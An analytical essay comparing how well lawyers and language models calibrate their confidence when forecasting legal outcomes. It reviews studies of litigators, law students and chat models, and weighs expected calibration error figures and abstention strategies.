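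A fair comparison should arguably adjust both the annotators' and the model's probabilities, or neither. The rescaled model's ECE of 2.34 points includes a correction based on known results, so it is fairer to compare the annotators' 17.5 points with the Longformer's 5.14 before rescaling. Even this comparison isn't quite equal, because training on outcomes also shapes a model's probabilities.

Researchers could easily adjust both sides. For the annotators, they could fit percentages to the ratings on half of the complaints and apply them to the other half. This would probably remove most of the annotators' calibration error, but the model would still be more accurate. The evidence therefore only partly supports the third premise, that the gap reflects more than accuracy or after-the-fact adjustment. Rescaling doesn't explain the gap between 17.5 and 5.14 points, but difficulty could explain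 a large part of it, and a simple correction of the ratings might remove most of the rest.

Being easy to recalibrate is a real advantage, because a client wants to know how far to trust a forecast, however the forecaster arrived at it. Developers can fit one temperature parameter and apply it to every later forecast with almost no extra work, and the correction won't lead the model to inflate its numbers to offset it. To correct a lawyer, a firm needs numerical forecasts with known outcomes, often 100 or more for each person, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). Many lawyers would take years to collect that many.

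But researchers can correct people's forecasts with much the same mathematics. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment in which 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was cancerous. The researchers modelled the errors with this formula:

log-odds of the true chance = α × log-odds of the stated chance + β

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If β is 0, the formula is the same as temperature scaling of a two-way forecast, with α equal to 1 ÷ T. The novices' average α was about 0.29 at the start, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3.5. So when they said 90%, the true chance was about 65%. LegalRoBERTa, one of the four overconfident class-action models, probably needed a temperature of about 7.7, so its probabilities were even more exaggerated than the novices', though on a very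 different task.

The right comparison depends on its purpose. A client choosing between a finished product and a lawyer's unaided estimate should compare them as offered, including any recalibration. A researcher testing whether models estimate their own uncertainty better than lawyers do should give both the same chance to learn from outcomes.

### Feedback and training for people

People can become better calibrated, but learning the outcomes seems to do little. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites studies in which people's calibration didn't improve even though they learned the right answer after every question. Rewarding people with a score such as the Brier score didn't help either. Successful training usually combined expert instruction with feedback on each person's calibration. Oskamp's 1962 experiment with psychology students fits this pattern, since feedback on calibration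 lowered their confidence and hardly changed their accuracy.

The blood cell experiment tested a cheaper method. The novices first judged 100 pictures and saw the right answer after each one. For each of the next 100, they saw a prediction from an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the classifier's answers. Finally, all three groups judged new pictures without help.

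Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its ECE fell by 4.6 points and its α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so when its members said 90%, the true chance was about 77%. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. People seem to have learned from the cautious probabilities to be less sure in general, but not which cells were hard to classify. Temperature scaling has a similar effect on a model. The novices took the final test in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. Experts might also respond differently.

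Evidence from longer training is mixed. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses a forecasting tournament in which organisers randomly assigned some people to a course on probability. Among newcomers, the 214 who took the course gave longer explanations and used more of the reasoning it taught than the 199 without training, but their forecasts weren't reliably more accurate. One debiasing method tried on lawyers also failed.

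Weather forecasters were the best-calibrated professionals in the early research. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes how they learned to sort similar weather situations into categories of likelihood and give a calibrated forecast for each category. Lawyers could do something similar by sorting new claims into a few types and looking up how often past claims of each type succeeded.

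## How well lawyers' confidence matches their results

The annotators in the class-action study were law students and company employees who read complaints from cases they weren't involved in. The broader claim therefore depends on a fourth premise, that these annotators are representative of expert lawyers. Practising lawyers might be better calibrated, because they estimate their clients' chances as part of the job and usually find out how each case ends. A few researchers have tested this by asking lawyers about their own cases and waiting for the results.

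### Forecasts by 481 litigators

*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), the largest US study of this kind, followed 481 trial lawyers from 44 states. Each lawyer picked a case due to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, of achieving it or better. After the expected trial date, the researchers phoned to ask how the case had ended and compared the result with the original goal.

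On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64.3% chance of reaching their goal, and 56.8% of them reached it, so they were overconfident by 7.5 points. The errors were larger among the least and most confident lawyers. The 65 lawyers who gave 45% or less gave about 27% on average, but 48% of them succeeded. Lawyers who gave between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated, and those who gave more than 65% were overconfident. Only 70% of those who gave 86% or more reached their goal, according to a press release from UC Irvine, where one of the researchers worked.

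The paper doesn't report an ECE, but its figures are enough to work out a minimum. The 65 least confident lawyers were underconfident by 21 points. For the whole sample to be overconfident by 7.5 points, the other 416 must have been overconfident by about 12 points on average. With these two groups as bins, the ECE is:

(65 ÷ 481) × 21 + (416 ÷ 481) × 12 ≈ 13 points

Splitting the bins further can't lower this figure, and using the paper's own six groups hardly changes it. For each group, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues published a t-value, which is the gap between confidence and success divided by its standard error. Multiplying the t-value by the standard error gives the approximate gap:

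| Confidence | Lawyers | Approximate gap | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45% | 65 | 21 points underconfident | 2.8 |
| 46–55% | 97 | close to 0 | 0.0 |
| 56–65% | 65 | 7 points overconfident | 0.9 |
| 66–75% | 119 | 11 points overconfident | 2.7 |
| 76–85% | 80 | 24 points overconfident | 4.0 |
| 86–100% | 55 | 23 points overconfident | 2.6 |
| All | 481 | | **13** |

Chance alone can't explain an ECE of 13 points. With groups of these sizes, perfectly calibrated lawyers would have an ECE of about 4 points on average, and the standard error of the measured ECE is about 2 points.

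The underconfidence at the bottom of the scale is the same mistake as the overconfidence at the top. A lawyer who gives a 27% chance of success is predicting failure with 73% confidence, but only 52% of those lawyers failed, so they were also overconfident by 21 points in the outcome they thought more likely. The lawyers' probabilities were too extreme at both ends, which is the error that a temperature above 1 corrects in a model.

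The lawyers' confidence had some predictive value. The success rate was about 22 points higher in the most confident group than in the least confident, but stated confidence was at least 59 points higher. A rough calculation from the six groups puts the lawyers' Brier score at about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Replacing their probabilities with each group's actual success rate would have improved the score to about 0.24. Giving every case the overall success rate of 57% would have scored almost as well.

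### Which lawyers were better calibrated

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were the most overconfident:

| Side | Lawyers | Mean confidence | Reached their goal | Later said they had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65.1% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 77.2% |
| Criminal defence | 65 | 50.1% | 43.7% | 60.1% |

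The plaintiffs' lawyers overrated their chances by 13.5 percentage points on average, and the defendants' lawyers by 2.5. The class-action annotators also tended to overrate plaintiffs' chances, at least when they were confident. In negligence cases, which include many injury claims, the lawyers' average confidence was 65%, but about half of them reached their goals.

Among criminal cases, lawyers' average confidence was closest to their success rate for crimes against people, such as assault and homicide, where they gave an average of 63.6% and succeeded in 61.1% of cases. For property and victimless crimes, they gave an average of 59.1% and succeeded in 47.9%. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues say in their discussion that lawyers were better calibrated on property and victimless crimes, but these averages suggest the opposite. There were only 48 property and victimless cases, so the 11-point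 gap could be due to chance.

Experience made no visible difference to calibration. The 231 lawyers with more than ten years in practice gave themselves a 63% chance of success on average and succeeded 55% of the time. The 220 with ten years or fewer gave themselves 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. Both groups were clearly overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that senior lawyers may take on harder cases, which could hide an improvement in their judgment. They also measured experience only by years in practice, so a lawyer with 20 years of contract work and one unusual injury claim would count as highly experienced.

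Female lawyers seem to have been somewhat better calibrated than male lawyers. Both groups were about equally confident, but 64% of the women reached their goals, compared with 55% of the men. Women were overconfident only when they put their chance of success above 75%, while men were overconfident above 65%. The evidence is weak, because the sample included only 99 women and the difference in success rates was not statistically significant.

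Lawyers' confidence also had almost no relation to the number of months left before trial. The researchers had expected it to grow as the trial approached, but they point out that the range of 6 to 12 months may have been too narrow to show a relation.

### Reasons for failure and memories of success

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tried to make the lawyers' predictions more realistic. They asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons why they might miss their goal before giving a probability, which had worked in some earlier studies using general knowledge questions. The other 269 gave their probability first or were never asked for reasons. Mean confidence was 64.3% in both groups, and both were overconfident at the upper end of the scale.

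The most common reasons the lawyers gave for expecting trouble concerned the facts of the case, such as weak evidence, followed by unpredictable judges and juries. Only about 3% of the reasons concerned the lawyers on either side, including their skill and preparation. Eighteen lawyers who were supposed to list reasons declined to give any.

The exercise may have helped lawyers who expected to fail. Among those who put their chance of success below 45%, the lawyers who had listed reasons were well calibrated, while the others were strongly underconfident. But this result may well be due to chance, because the two groups had only 27 and 38 members and it is hard to see why thinking about failure would reduce underconfidence.

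Lawyers also remembered their results as better than they were. In the follow-up interviews, the researchers asked whether the lawyers had reached their minimum goal, without reminding them what they had said. About 66% said yes, but only 57% had. The lawyers had predicted success in 64% of cases, so they would look almost perfectly calibrated on average if judged by their own recollections. About two thirds of those who missed their goal said they were pleased with the outcome.

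Some of this satisfaction may be reasonable. New evidence can turn up during a lawsuit, and a result that looked poor at the start may be good by the end. But a lawyer who revises the goal and forgets the original one can't learn from the result, which could help explain why long experience brought no improvement. A firm could easily avoid the problem by writing down each goal, and the estimated probability of achieving it, at the start of a case.

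### Earlier research on lawyers' own cases

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues built on a 1988 study by Elizabeth Loftus and Willem Wagenaar, which used the same basic method. Loftus and Wagenaar asked criminal defence lawyers at training seminars to state a goal and their probability of achieving it, such as a 75% chance of an acquittal. The lawyers were overconfident, and so was a second group who defended civil cases.

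Marijke Malsch's 1990 research on Dutch criminal lawyers had more favourable results. As Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe it, the more confident lawyers succeeded more often. Specialists, defined by how many cases they handled each year in a particular field, were better calibrated than general practitioners. Older lawyers were also better calibrated than younger ones, but this was unrelated to how long they had practised.

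If the finding about specialists is right, years in practice are a poor measure of expertise. A lawyer who handles 50 similar cases a year sees the same kind of forecast succeed or fail many times, much as a weather forecaster does, while a lawyer in general practice may wait years for a second case of the same kind.

Malsch returned to these findings in a chapter of *Eenvoud en verscheidenheid* (Ruiter, Bernasco and colleagues, 2013), a Dutch collection of essays. She explains that lawyers who recognised the complexity of a case gave themselves lower chances and were right more often than those who underestimated it. She thinks expert forecasts fail mainly because people don't account for uncertain factors, which lets their wish to win influence the estimate more.

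She also found that Dutch women were less overconfident than the men, partly because they set lower goals and so reached them more often. They also took personal feedback more seriously, and their predictions improved over time while the men's got worse. Lower goals could also explain why women in the US study succeeded slightly more often at the same level of confidence. A lawyer who sets modest goals may be better calibrated without being better at forecasting, and could achieve less for the client.

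### How forecasting one's own case differs

The litigators were predicting the results of their own cases, so they knew the evidence, the client and often the opposing lawyer. For this reason alone, one would expect them to do better than the annotators, who were reading strangers' complaints.

The litigators also chose what to predict. A lawyer can make a 90% forecast more likely to come true by choosing an easy goal, such as any settlement at all, or less likely by choosing an ambitious one. Overconfidence in this study could therefore mean that lawyers misjudged their chances, or that they set ambitious goals and didn't lower their probabilities enough. Either would mislead clients, but a clean comparison between forecasters requires a fixed question, such as whether the court will reverse.

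In the litigators' study, about 59% of the cases ended in a settlement, 31% went to trial and the rest ended in a dismissal or some other ruling. A forecast therefore often depended on what the other side would agree to pay, which lawyers can influence through negotiation. A settlement counted as a success only if it met the lawyer's goal. That is closer to what a client would want to know than the class-action labels, which counted every settlement as a win for the plaintiff.

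Lawyers' ability to influence the result may make them overconfident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues contrast them with weather forecasters, who cannot affect the weather. People tend to overrate their chances when they feel in control of an outcome, and a lawyer may give too little weight to the judge, the jury and the opponent.

Lawyers are also under pressure to appear sure of themselves. Loftus and Wagenaar wrote that lawyers "need to feel and display overconfidence in order to attract clients". But the litigators gave their forecasts to researchers, who used code names for the cases, so they had no client to impress. If they exaggerated, it was probably out of habit or because they believed what they said. Lawyers also have some reason to admit doubt, because, according to Malsch, a judge may become suspicious of a lawyer who never does.

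### Taking a side

Experiments with law students suggest that arguing for one side quickly biases a forecast. Spamann (2024) found that students acting as advocates overrated their side after working on a case for 40 minutes or less. A simple intervention didn't remove the bias. He describes an earlier study by Eigen and Listokin that found the same bias in students at the end of a moot court competition, where students argue practice cases. Half of those students had spent more than 30 hours preparing, so greater familiarity with both sides' arguments evidently hadn't removed the bias.

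Earlier experiments had produced bias in a short time, but they asked about a matter of fact and had students play the parties to the dispute. Spamann tested whether the bias would also appear when the question was one of law and the students acted as lawyers. The result makes it harder to attribute litigators' overconfidence to fees and reputation alone, since the students had neither at stake.

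Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to remove the bias that comes from taking one side. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) had people play a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, then step out of the role and predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured the side they had played, even though they could earn a substantial reward for accuracy. The bias also persisted when they were told the prediction was to prepare for plea bargaining, where a realistic estimate would be especially useful. Engel and Glöckner attribute this to people's tendency to interpret evidence so that it fits together, which means that once someone has built a coherent case for one side, the evidence continues to look favourable to that side.

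The litigators' results are therefore limited evidence about neutral lawyers, since all 481 had taken a side. The annotators were neutral, but a lawyer whom a court or an insurer hires to assess someone else's case might be better calibrated than either group, with access to the full file and no client to defend. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend this kind of outside review, citing a programme in Northern California in which neutral evaluators assessed cases early on and lawyers reported changing their initial views as a result. But changing a view doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, and the researchers say the effect of outside advice on lawyers' forecasts still needs study.

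*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002), which reports research covering injury, custody and antitrust cases, found that lawyers give a possible outcome a higher probability when it is described in more detail. A complaint describes only the plaintiff's version in detail, which may have led the annotators to overrate plaintiffs even though they had no stake in the result.

### The lawyers who dropped out

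The researchers in the litigators' study could follow up only 481 (56%) of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, so many forecasts couldn't be checked against a result. In most of the missing cases, the court had postponed the trial until after the study ended. In others, a new lawyer had taken over or the original lawyer no longer wanted to take part. A few lawyers couldn't remember which case they had chosen.

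Delayed cases could be more complex than the rest, or the delay itself could help one side. If the 378 missing lawyers were as confident on average as the others, they would have had to reach their goals about 74% of the time for the full group's success rate to match its average confidence of 64.3%. Only 57% of the lawyers whose cases finished on time reached their goals, so the missing cases probably don't account for all of the average overconfidence. They could still change its size considerably.

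The sample was also unrepresentative in other ways. The researchers recruited 59% of the lawyers at training seminars and the rest from lists of local lawyers. Some of the lawyers they contacted refused to reveal a goal or a probability. Each lawyer also chose which case to discuss and later reported how it had ended. Lawyers might prefer to discuss promising cases, which could raise both their confidence and their success rate.

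### Disagreement about the law

Lawyers may disagree about a case even when they have no stake in it and know the same facts. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, by Belitz, Engert and Michl, explains this with a model in which both judges and lawyers make random errors in working out what the law requires. Lawyers can't observe the correct legal standard, so each relies on a personal reading of it, and different lawyers will often give very different probabilities for the same case.

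The model also predicts that lawyers who think the plaintiff should win will give the plaintiff a higher chance of winning. Belitz and colleagues argue that this can be sensible, because a lawyer's own view is evidence about the law and the judge is trying to answer the same question. Psychologists often treat it as a bias, because people seem to assume that others agree with them. An experiment with 215 law students and four cases largely confirmed the model's predictions.

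The experiment can't show whether the students were well calibrated, because four cases provide only four outcomes, however many people predict them. It does suggest that a single lawyer's probability is an unreliable guide to what most lawyers think. If one lawyer says 80% and another says 40% after reading the same file, a client who consults only one of them won't learn that they disagree.

### Who counts as an expert

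Studies that compare models with experts use "expert" for people who have very different knowledge and work from very different material. In the Indian research that Semo and colleagues cite, five experts matched the judges 94% of the time, but they could read the court's own reasoning. Their score therefore measures how well experts understand a judgment, and no judgment exists yet when a client is deciding whether to sue.

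In the Brazilian study, every model beat the 22 experts at predicting whether a federal appeal court had reversed an earlier decision. The dataset behind those models held more than 765,000 cases, compared with about 35,000 in the Indian study. Models trained on so many decisions by one court may recognise patterns that no individual could see in a career. This might explain why the models did better than the experts in Brazil but worse in India, though the two studies also differed in their courts, experts and texts.

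For both groups of experts, Semo and colleagues report only accuracy, so their figures don't show whether either group was well calibrated.

Formal expertise doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, even on a narrow subject. In *How Will the Court Decide?*, Blaufus, Bob and colleagues (2016) asked German tax advisers, tax officials and laypeople to predict five real cases from the country's highest tax court. The professionals got 2.39 right on average and the laypeople 2.49, a difference that was not statistically significant. Professionals with more tax expertise did no better than the others.

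Five cases are too few to judge a profession, and disputes that reach a country's highest tax court are likely to be unusually hard to predict. Tax advisers may be excellent at recognising the many claims that nobody would take that far. Still, the result makes the annotators' accuracy of 53.5% less surprising. Qualified specialists might not have done much better if the complaints gave little indication of the outcome.

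The evidence therefore partly supports the fourth premise. Practising lawyers are overconfident too, and the litigators' ECE of about 13 points is well above the Longformer's 5.14. But the litigators were predicting whether they would reach goals they had set themselves, in cases where they had taken a side. Their ECE also averages over all kinds of lawyers, and Malsch's findings suggest that specialists would do better. For a class action, the relevant expert would be a lawyer who handles many such suits every year, knows how often each type settles and has no stake in the one at hand. None of these studies measured how well calibrated such lawyers are.

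## How well language models' confidence holds up on legal questions

The fifth premise is that the Longformer, a small classifier trained on class actions with known outcomes, is representative of language models in general. People asking an AI system about a lawsuit today are more likely to use a chat model.

Researchers have tested chat models mostly on legal questions whose answers an expert can check today, such as which court decided a case or whether a contract is valid. Good calibration on these questions is only indirect evidence of good calibration in predicting the outcome of a pending lawsuit, which doesn't exist yet and depends on evidence and negotiation as well as law.

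### Three ways to measure a chat model's confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions and recorded how likely each model was to continue with A, B, C or D. They scaled the four probabilities to add up to 100%. For questions without fixed options, they had GPT-4o write an answer, showed it that answer again and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

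Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which any user can do.

Researchers can also measure confidence by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree. If seven answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%. This works only if the answers can vary, which depends on a setting called temperature. It is the same T as in temperature scaling, but here it affects how the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word with the probability it assigned to that word, while at 0 it should always pick the most probable word.

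These measures can differ for a single forecast. Suppose a model asked about an appeal gives "affirm" a probability of 60% and "reverse" 40%. At a temperature of 1, about six of ten answers will be "affirm", so repeated answers give roughly the same confidence as the word probabilities. At a temperature of 0, all ten will be "affirm", which is 100% agreement. If asked for its confidence, the model may write 90%. Word probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers. After three paragraphs in favour of affirming, "affirm" may have a probability close to 100%, even though another attempt might have argued for reversal.

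Each method also has practical limits. Developers often keep word probabilities private. Asking a question ten times allows only 11 levels of confidence, and if the true agreement rate is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes research on legal interpretation in which some models, even at a temperature of 0, gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence less accurate than word probabilities, although careful prompting produced well-calibrated numbers on short-answer questions.

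### Facts about decided cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about US federal court cases, such as who wrote an opinion or which court decided a case. The researchers couldn't see word probabilities for three of the models, so they estimated each model's confidence by counting how many of ten answers at a temperature of 1 matched its answer at a temperature of 0.

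On questions with checkable answers, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident:

| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 5.7 points | 4.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.9 points | 5.1 points |
| GPT-4 | 19.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama 2 | 42.1 points | 3.5 points |

GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Rescaling the confidences, much as temperature scaling does, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of all four models to about 5 points or less. For Llama 2, this pushed every confidence below 30%, which is appropriate for a model that is usually wrong but doesn't help a lawyer much.

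Asking Llama 2 the same question repeatedly helped reveal its errors on one task but not on another. When asked for the citations of district court cases, it was wrong almost every time, but its ECE was only 2.2 points because its answers kept changing. When asked whether 5,000 real Supreme Court cases existed, with three worked examples in the prompt, it denied them all. It gave the same wrong answer almost every time, so its ECE was 99.8 points.

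One of the questions was whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision below. The cases were already decided, so a model could answer from memory rather than predict the outcome. When asked without examples, GPT-4 was wrong about 40% of the time for the Supreme Court and 49% for the federal appeals courts. After rescaling, every model's ECE on this question was 0.3 points or less, mostly because the models were guessing and their rescaled confidence reflected that.

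### Finding the right holding

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested much newer models on a task closer to legal research. The model reads a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, then chooses the earlier case's holding (the legal conclusion the court reached) from five options. In 31% of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

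In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. When none of the listed holdings was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, or on roughly 190 questions. Its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 29 points.

GPT-6 Luna probably wasn't much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In the main study, it answered 62% of the questions correctly when some holdings were missing. If its accuracy was similar in the pilot, an expected calibration error of 29 points means its confidence averaged at most 91% across all answers, no higher than its average on the wrong ones.

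Demir also tested two "decision models" on the same questions. These are language models that return a probability for each option instead of text, a type the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. The two models' ECEs were 7 and 8 points. This result fits the earlier finding that internal probabilities are more reliable than stated ones, but the pilot compared different models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the method. GPT-6 Luna might also do better with more time to reason, since Michael and colleagues found reasoning models much better calibrated on general questions.

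### High-confidence errors are not a measure of calibration

A lawyer may care most about answers that are both confident and wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) measured these by giving three consumer AI systems 60 short scenarios in Indian contract law and asking for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. They defined the high-confidence error rate as the share of all answers that were wrong and had a confidence rating of 9 or 10.

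| System | Right | Mean rating | Wrong answers rated 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 4 of 7 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 9 of 14 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 of 19 | 31.7% |

The high-confidence error rate depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and John and colleagues say it isn't a formal estimate of calibration. If a rating of 9 means 90% confidence, a system that rates every answer 9 and is right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have a high-confidence error rate of 10%. If 8 means 80%, a system that rates every answer 8 and is right half the time would be overconfident by 30 points but have a rate of zero, because 8 doesn't count as high confidence.

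If each rating point is worth ten percentage points, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by about 6 percentage points for ChatGPT, 11 for Perplexity and 23 for Meta AI. With 60 questions, chance could easily explain ChatGPT's gap but not Meta AI's. The conversion is as uncertain here as it was for the annotators' ratings. The instruction to answer like a justice of India's Supreme Court and give a definitive verdict may also have raised the systems' ratings.

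The systems did worst on ten scenarios about a 2018 change in the law, where accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%. One scenario depended on whether the change applied to older contracts, which was still unsettled after the Supreme Court recalled its ruling. Meta AI answered as if the point were settled and rated its confidence at 10.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 law students about how they check AI output, but the students didn't answer the scenarios, so the study can't show whether the students were better calibrated than the systems.

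### Predicting the outcome of a case

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) is closer to the class-action comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were given the facts of 200 European Court of Human Rights cases and estimated the probability that the court had found at least one violation. They also scored each paragraph of the facts separately. Saka works at JudicialMind and recommends building the kind of system the paper tests, so there may be a commercial interest in the results.

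| How the probability was obtained | ECE, Claude Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability for the case | 15.8 points | 20.5 points |
| Average of the model's paragraph scores | 16.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Paragraph scores combined by a "fusion" step | 45.7 points | 46.3 points |

Judged by the models' own probabilities, one model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the annotators' 17.5 points and the other had a lower one. Both were slightly above the litigators' roughly 13 points and well above the Longformer's 5.14. With 200 cases and ten bins, chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 9 points, so both models were probably miscalibrated, but the difference between them may be due to chance.

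The sample could have made the models look worse calibrated than they are. The court found a violation in about 90% of the full set of 1,000 cases, but Saka selected 100 cases with a violation and 100 without. This kept nearly all the cases without a violation and only about one in nine of the others. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of a violation to a group of cases, and 90% of them in the full set do involve one. After the selection, only about half of the group's remaining cases would involve a violation, so the model would look overconfident by about 40 points. Saka doesn't mention telling the models that the sample was balanced.

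The test was also easier because the facts came from the court's own judgments. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) points out that courts often finalise their statements of the facts only once they know the result, and so calls the task retrospective classification rather than prediction. Saka acknowledges that the models may also have read some of the judgments during training.

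The two chat models separated cases with a violation from cases without one fairly well. In pairs with one case of each kind, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the case with a violation the higher probability 83% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 85% of the time. But a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, trained on 9,000 earlier cases, did so about 83% of the time. The chat models ranked these cases little or no better than it did, despite their much broader training in law and language.

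### How a later calculation can ruin the probabilities

The fusion step more than doubled the ECE, although it used scores from the same models. One part of the step starts from the 89.8% rate of violations in the training data and treats each paragraph as separate evidence. A paragraph therefore raises the probability of a violation only if its score is above 89.8%, and a paragraph scored at 70% lowers it.

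In Saka's example, the national courts had rejected a father's paternity claim as too late. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the nine paragraphs between 56% and 97%, with an average of 79%, and put the overall chance of a violation at 70%. The court found a violation. But five of the nine scores were below 89.8%, and multiplying the evidence reduced the probability to 12%.

According to Saka, the multiplication step pulls probabilities towards a violation, the more common outcome. In this example, however, it lowers the probability of a violation, and in a later test it gave 96% of cases a probability of zero. If nearly every case in a balanced sample has a probability close to zero, about half of those confident forecasts will be wrong and the ECE will be close to 50 points, which is roughly what Saka observed.

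A law firm that buys a product built on a chat model can't rely on calibration figures for the chat model alone, because the product may change the model's probabilities before anyone sees them.

### Does the Longformer stand for chat models?

Training on the task itself can greatly improve calibration. Demir measured the word probabilities of Qwen3-8B, a small chat model that anyone can download, on the questions about holdings and found an ECE of 50.4 points. Training on 10,000 similar questions with correct answers, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor, lowered the ECE to 2.3 points and raised accuracy from 44% to 75%. Another copy, trained to reproduce a decision model's probabilities without seeing any correct answers, reached an ECE of 2.5 points.

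The Longformer was trained on outcomes and the chat models that Saka tested apparently weren't, so its low ECE is weak evidence about a chat model that a client consults directly. Four other models in the class-action study were also trained on outcomes but had ECEs above 23 points, so this training doesn't guarantee good calibration. Santosh and colleagues found that larger classifiers trained on European Court cases were more accurate than smaller ones but tended to be overconfident.

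The fifth premise is therefore not true in general. Some language models are well calibrated on some legal tasks, mostly after training or rescaling on similar cases. But the stated confidence of recent chat models has been about as unreliable as the lawyers', or worse.

That comparison is rough because lawyers and chat models did not give probabilities for the same cases in any of these studies. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* also compares forecasts of different cases when it contrasts its model's most confident forecasts with the poor calibration of the 481 litigators.

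### Abstaining when unsure

If a model's confidence is informative, a firm can accept the answers above some confidence cut-off and send the rest to a lawyer. Under Saka's rule for choosing the cut-off, the firm accepts an answer only if the chance of an error is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $200 and a mistake costs $2,000, the firm should accept only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right.

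This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. GPT-6 Luna's confidence averaged 91% on questions where every holding it picked was wrong, so a 90% cut-off wouldn't have meant a 10% risk of error. Demir found that the cut-off still reduced wrong picks considerably, but doesn't report how many correct answers it removed. A firm would need to test cut-offs on questions with known answers to find a suitable one.

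In the main study, Demir offered "none of these" as an option and didn't ask the chat models for a confidence. The models differed greatly in how readily they chose it:

| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

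Jev was the most cautious but rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. Gemini 3.8 Flash was nearly as good at detecting when the answer was missing, and it refused unnecessarily far less often.

Agreement between two models can also indicate confidence. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but the share of questions that a person would have had to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

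Santosh and colleagues compared 80 combinations of classifier, training method and confidence measure on European Court cases. They got the most reliable confidence estimates by running a classifier many times, with different parts switched off at random each time. This method resembles asking a chat model the same question repeatedly, and takes more computing power than reading a single probability.

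Saka also built a system that decided the clearest cases automatically. In tests on the full 1,000 cases, it decided 14% and got 96.8% of those right. This accuracy is less impressive given that always answering "violation" would have been right about 90% of the time. The test seems to have used word frequencies instead of a chat model, since the chat models were given only 200 of the cases.

### Are models unsure where people are unsure?

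A model could also match a lawyer by being uncertain about the same cases. Xu and colleagues compared a small classifier with judges' votes at the European Court and found that temperature scaling didn't make it uncertain about the same cases as the judges.

Xu and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, training the classifier on the shares of judges who had voted each way instead of on the final decision alone. The average distance from the votes fell only from 26.2 points to 25.8, and on split decisions from 41.0 to 40.7. One reason may be that the classifier had few examples of serious disagreement to learn from. The judges had split on only about 7% of the alleged violations, and many of those splits involved a single dissenter.

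A related question is whether chat models can predict how ordinary people understand the words of a law or contract. Judges sometimes need to know whether most people would call an electric scooter a "vehicle". If 60% would, a model that matches human judgment should give "yes" a probability of about 60%. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to the prompt altered models' answers, and that even the best models were weak predictors of what native English speakers thought. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which appears to describe the same research in more detail, reports that some models gave the same answer to most questions whatever the scenario.

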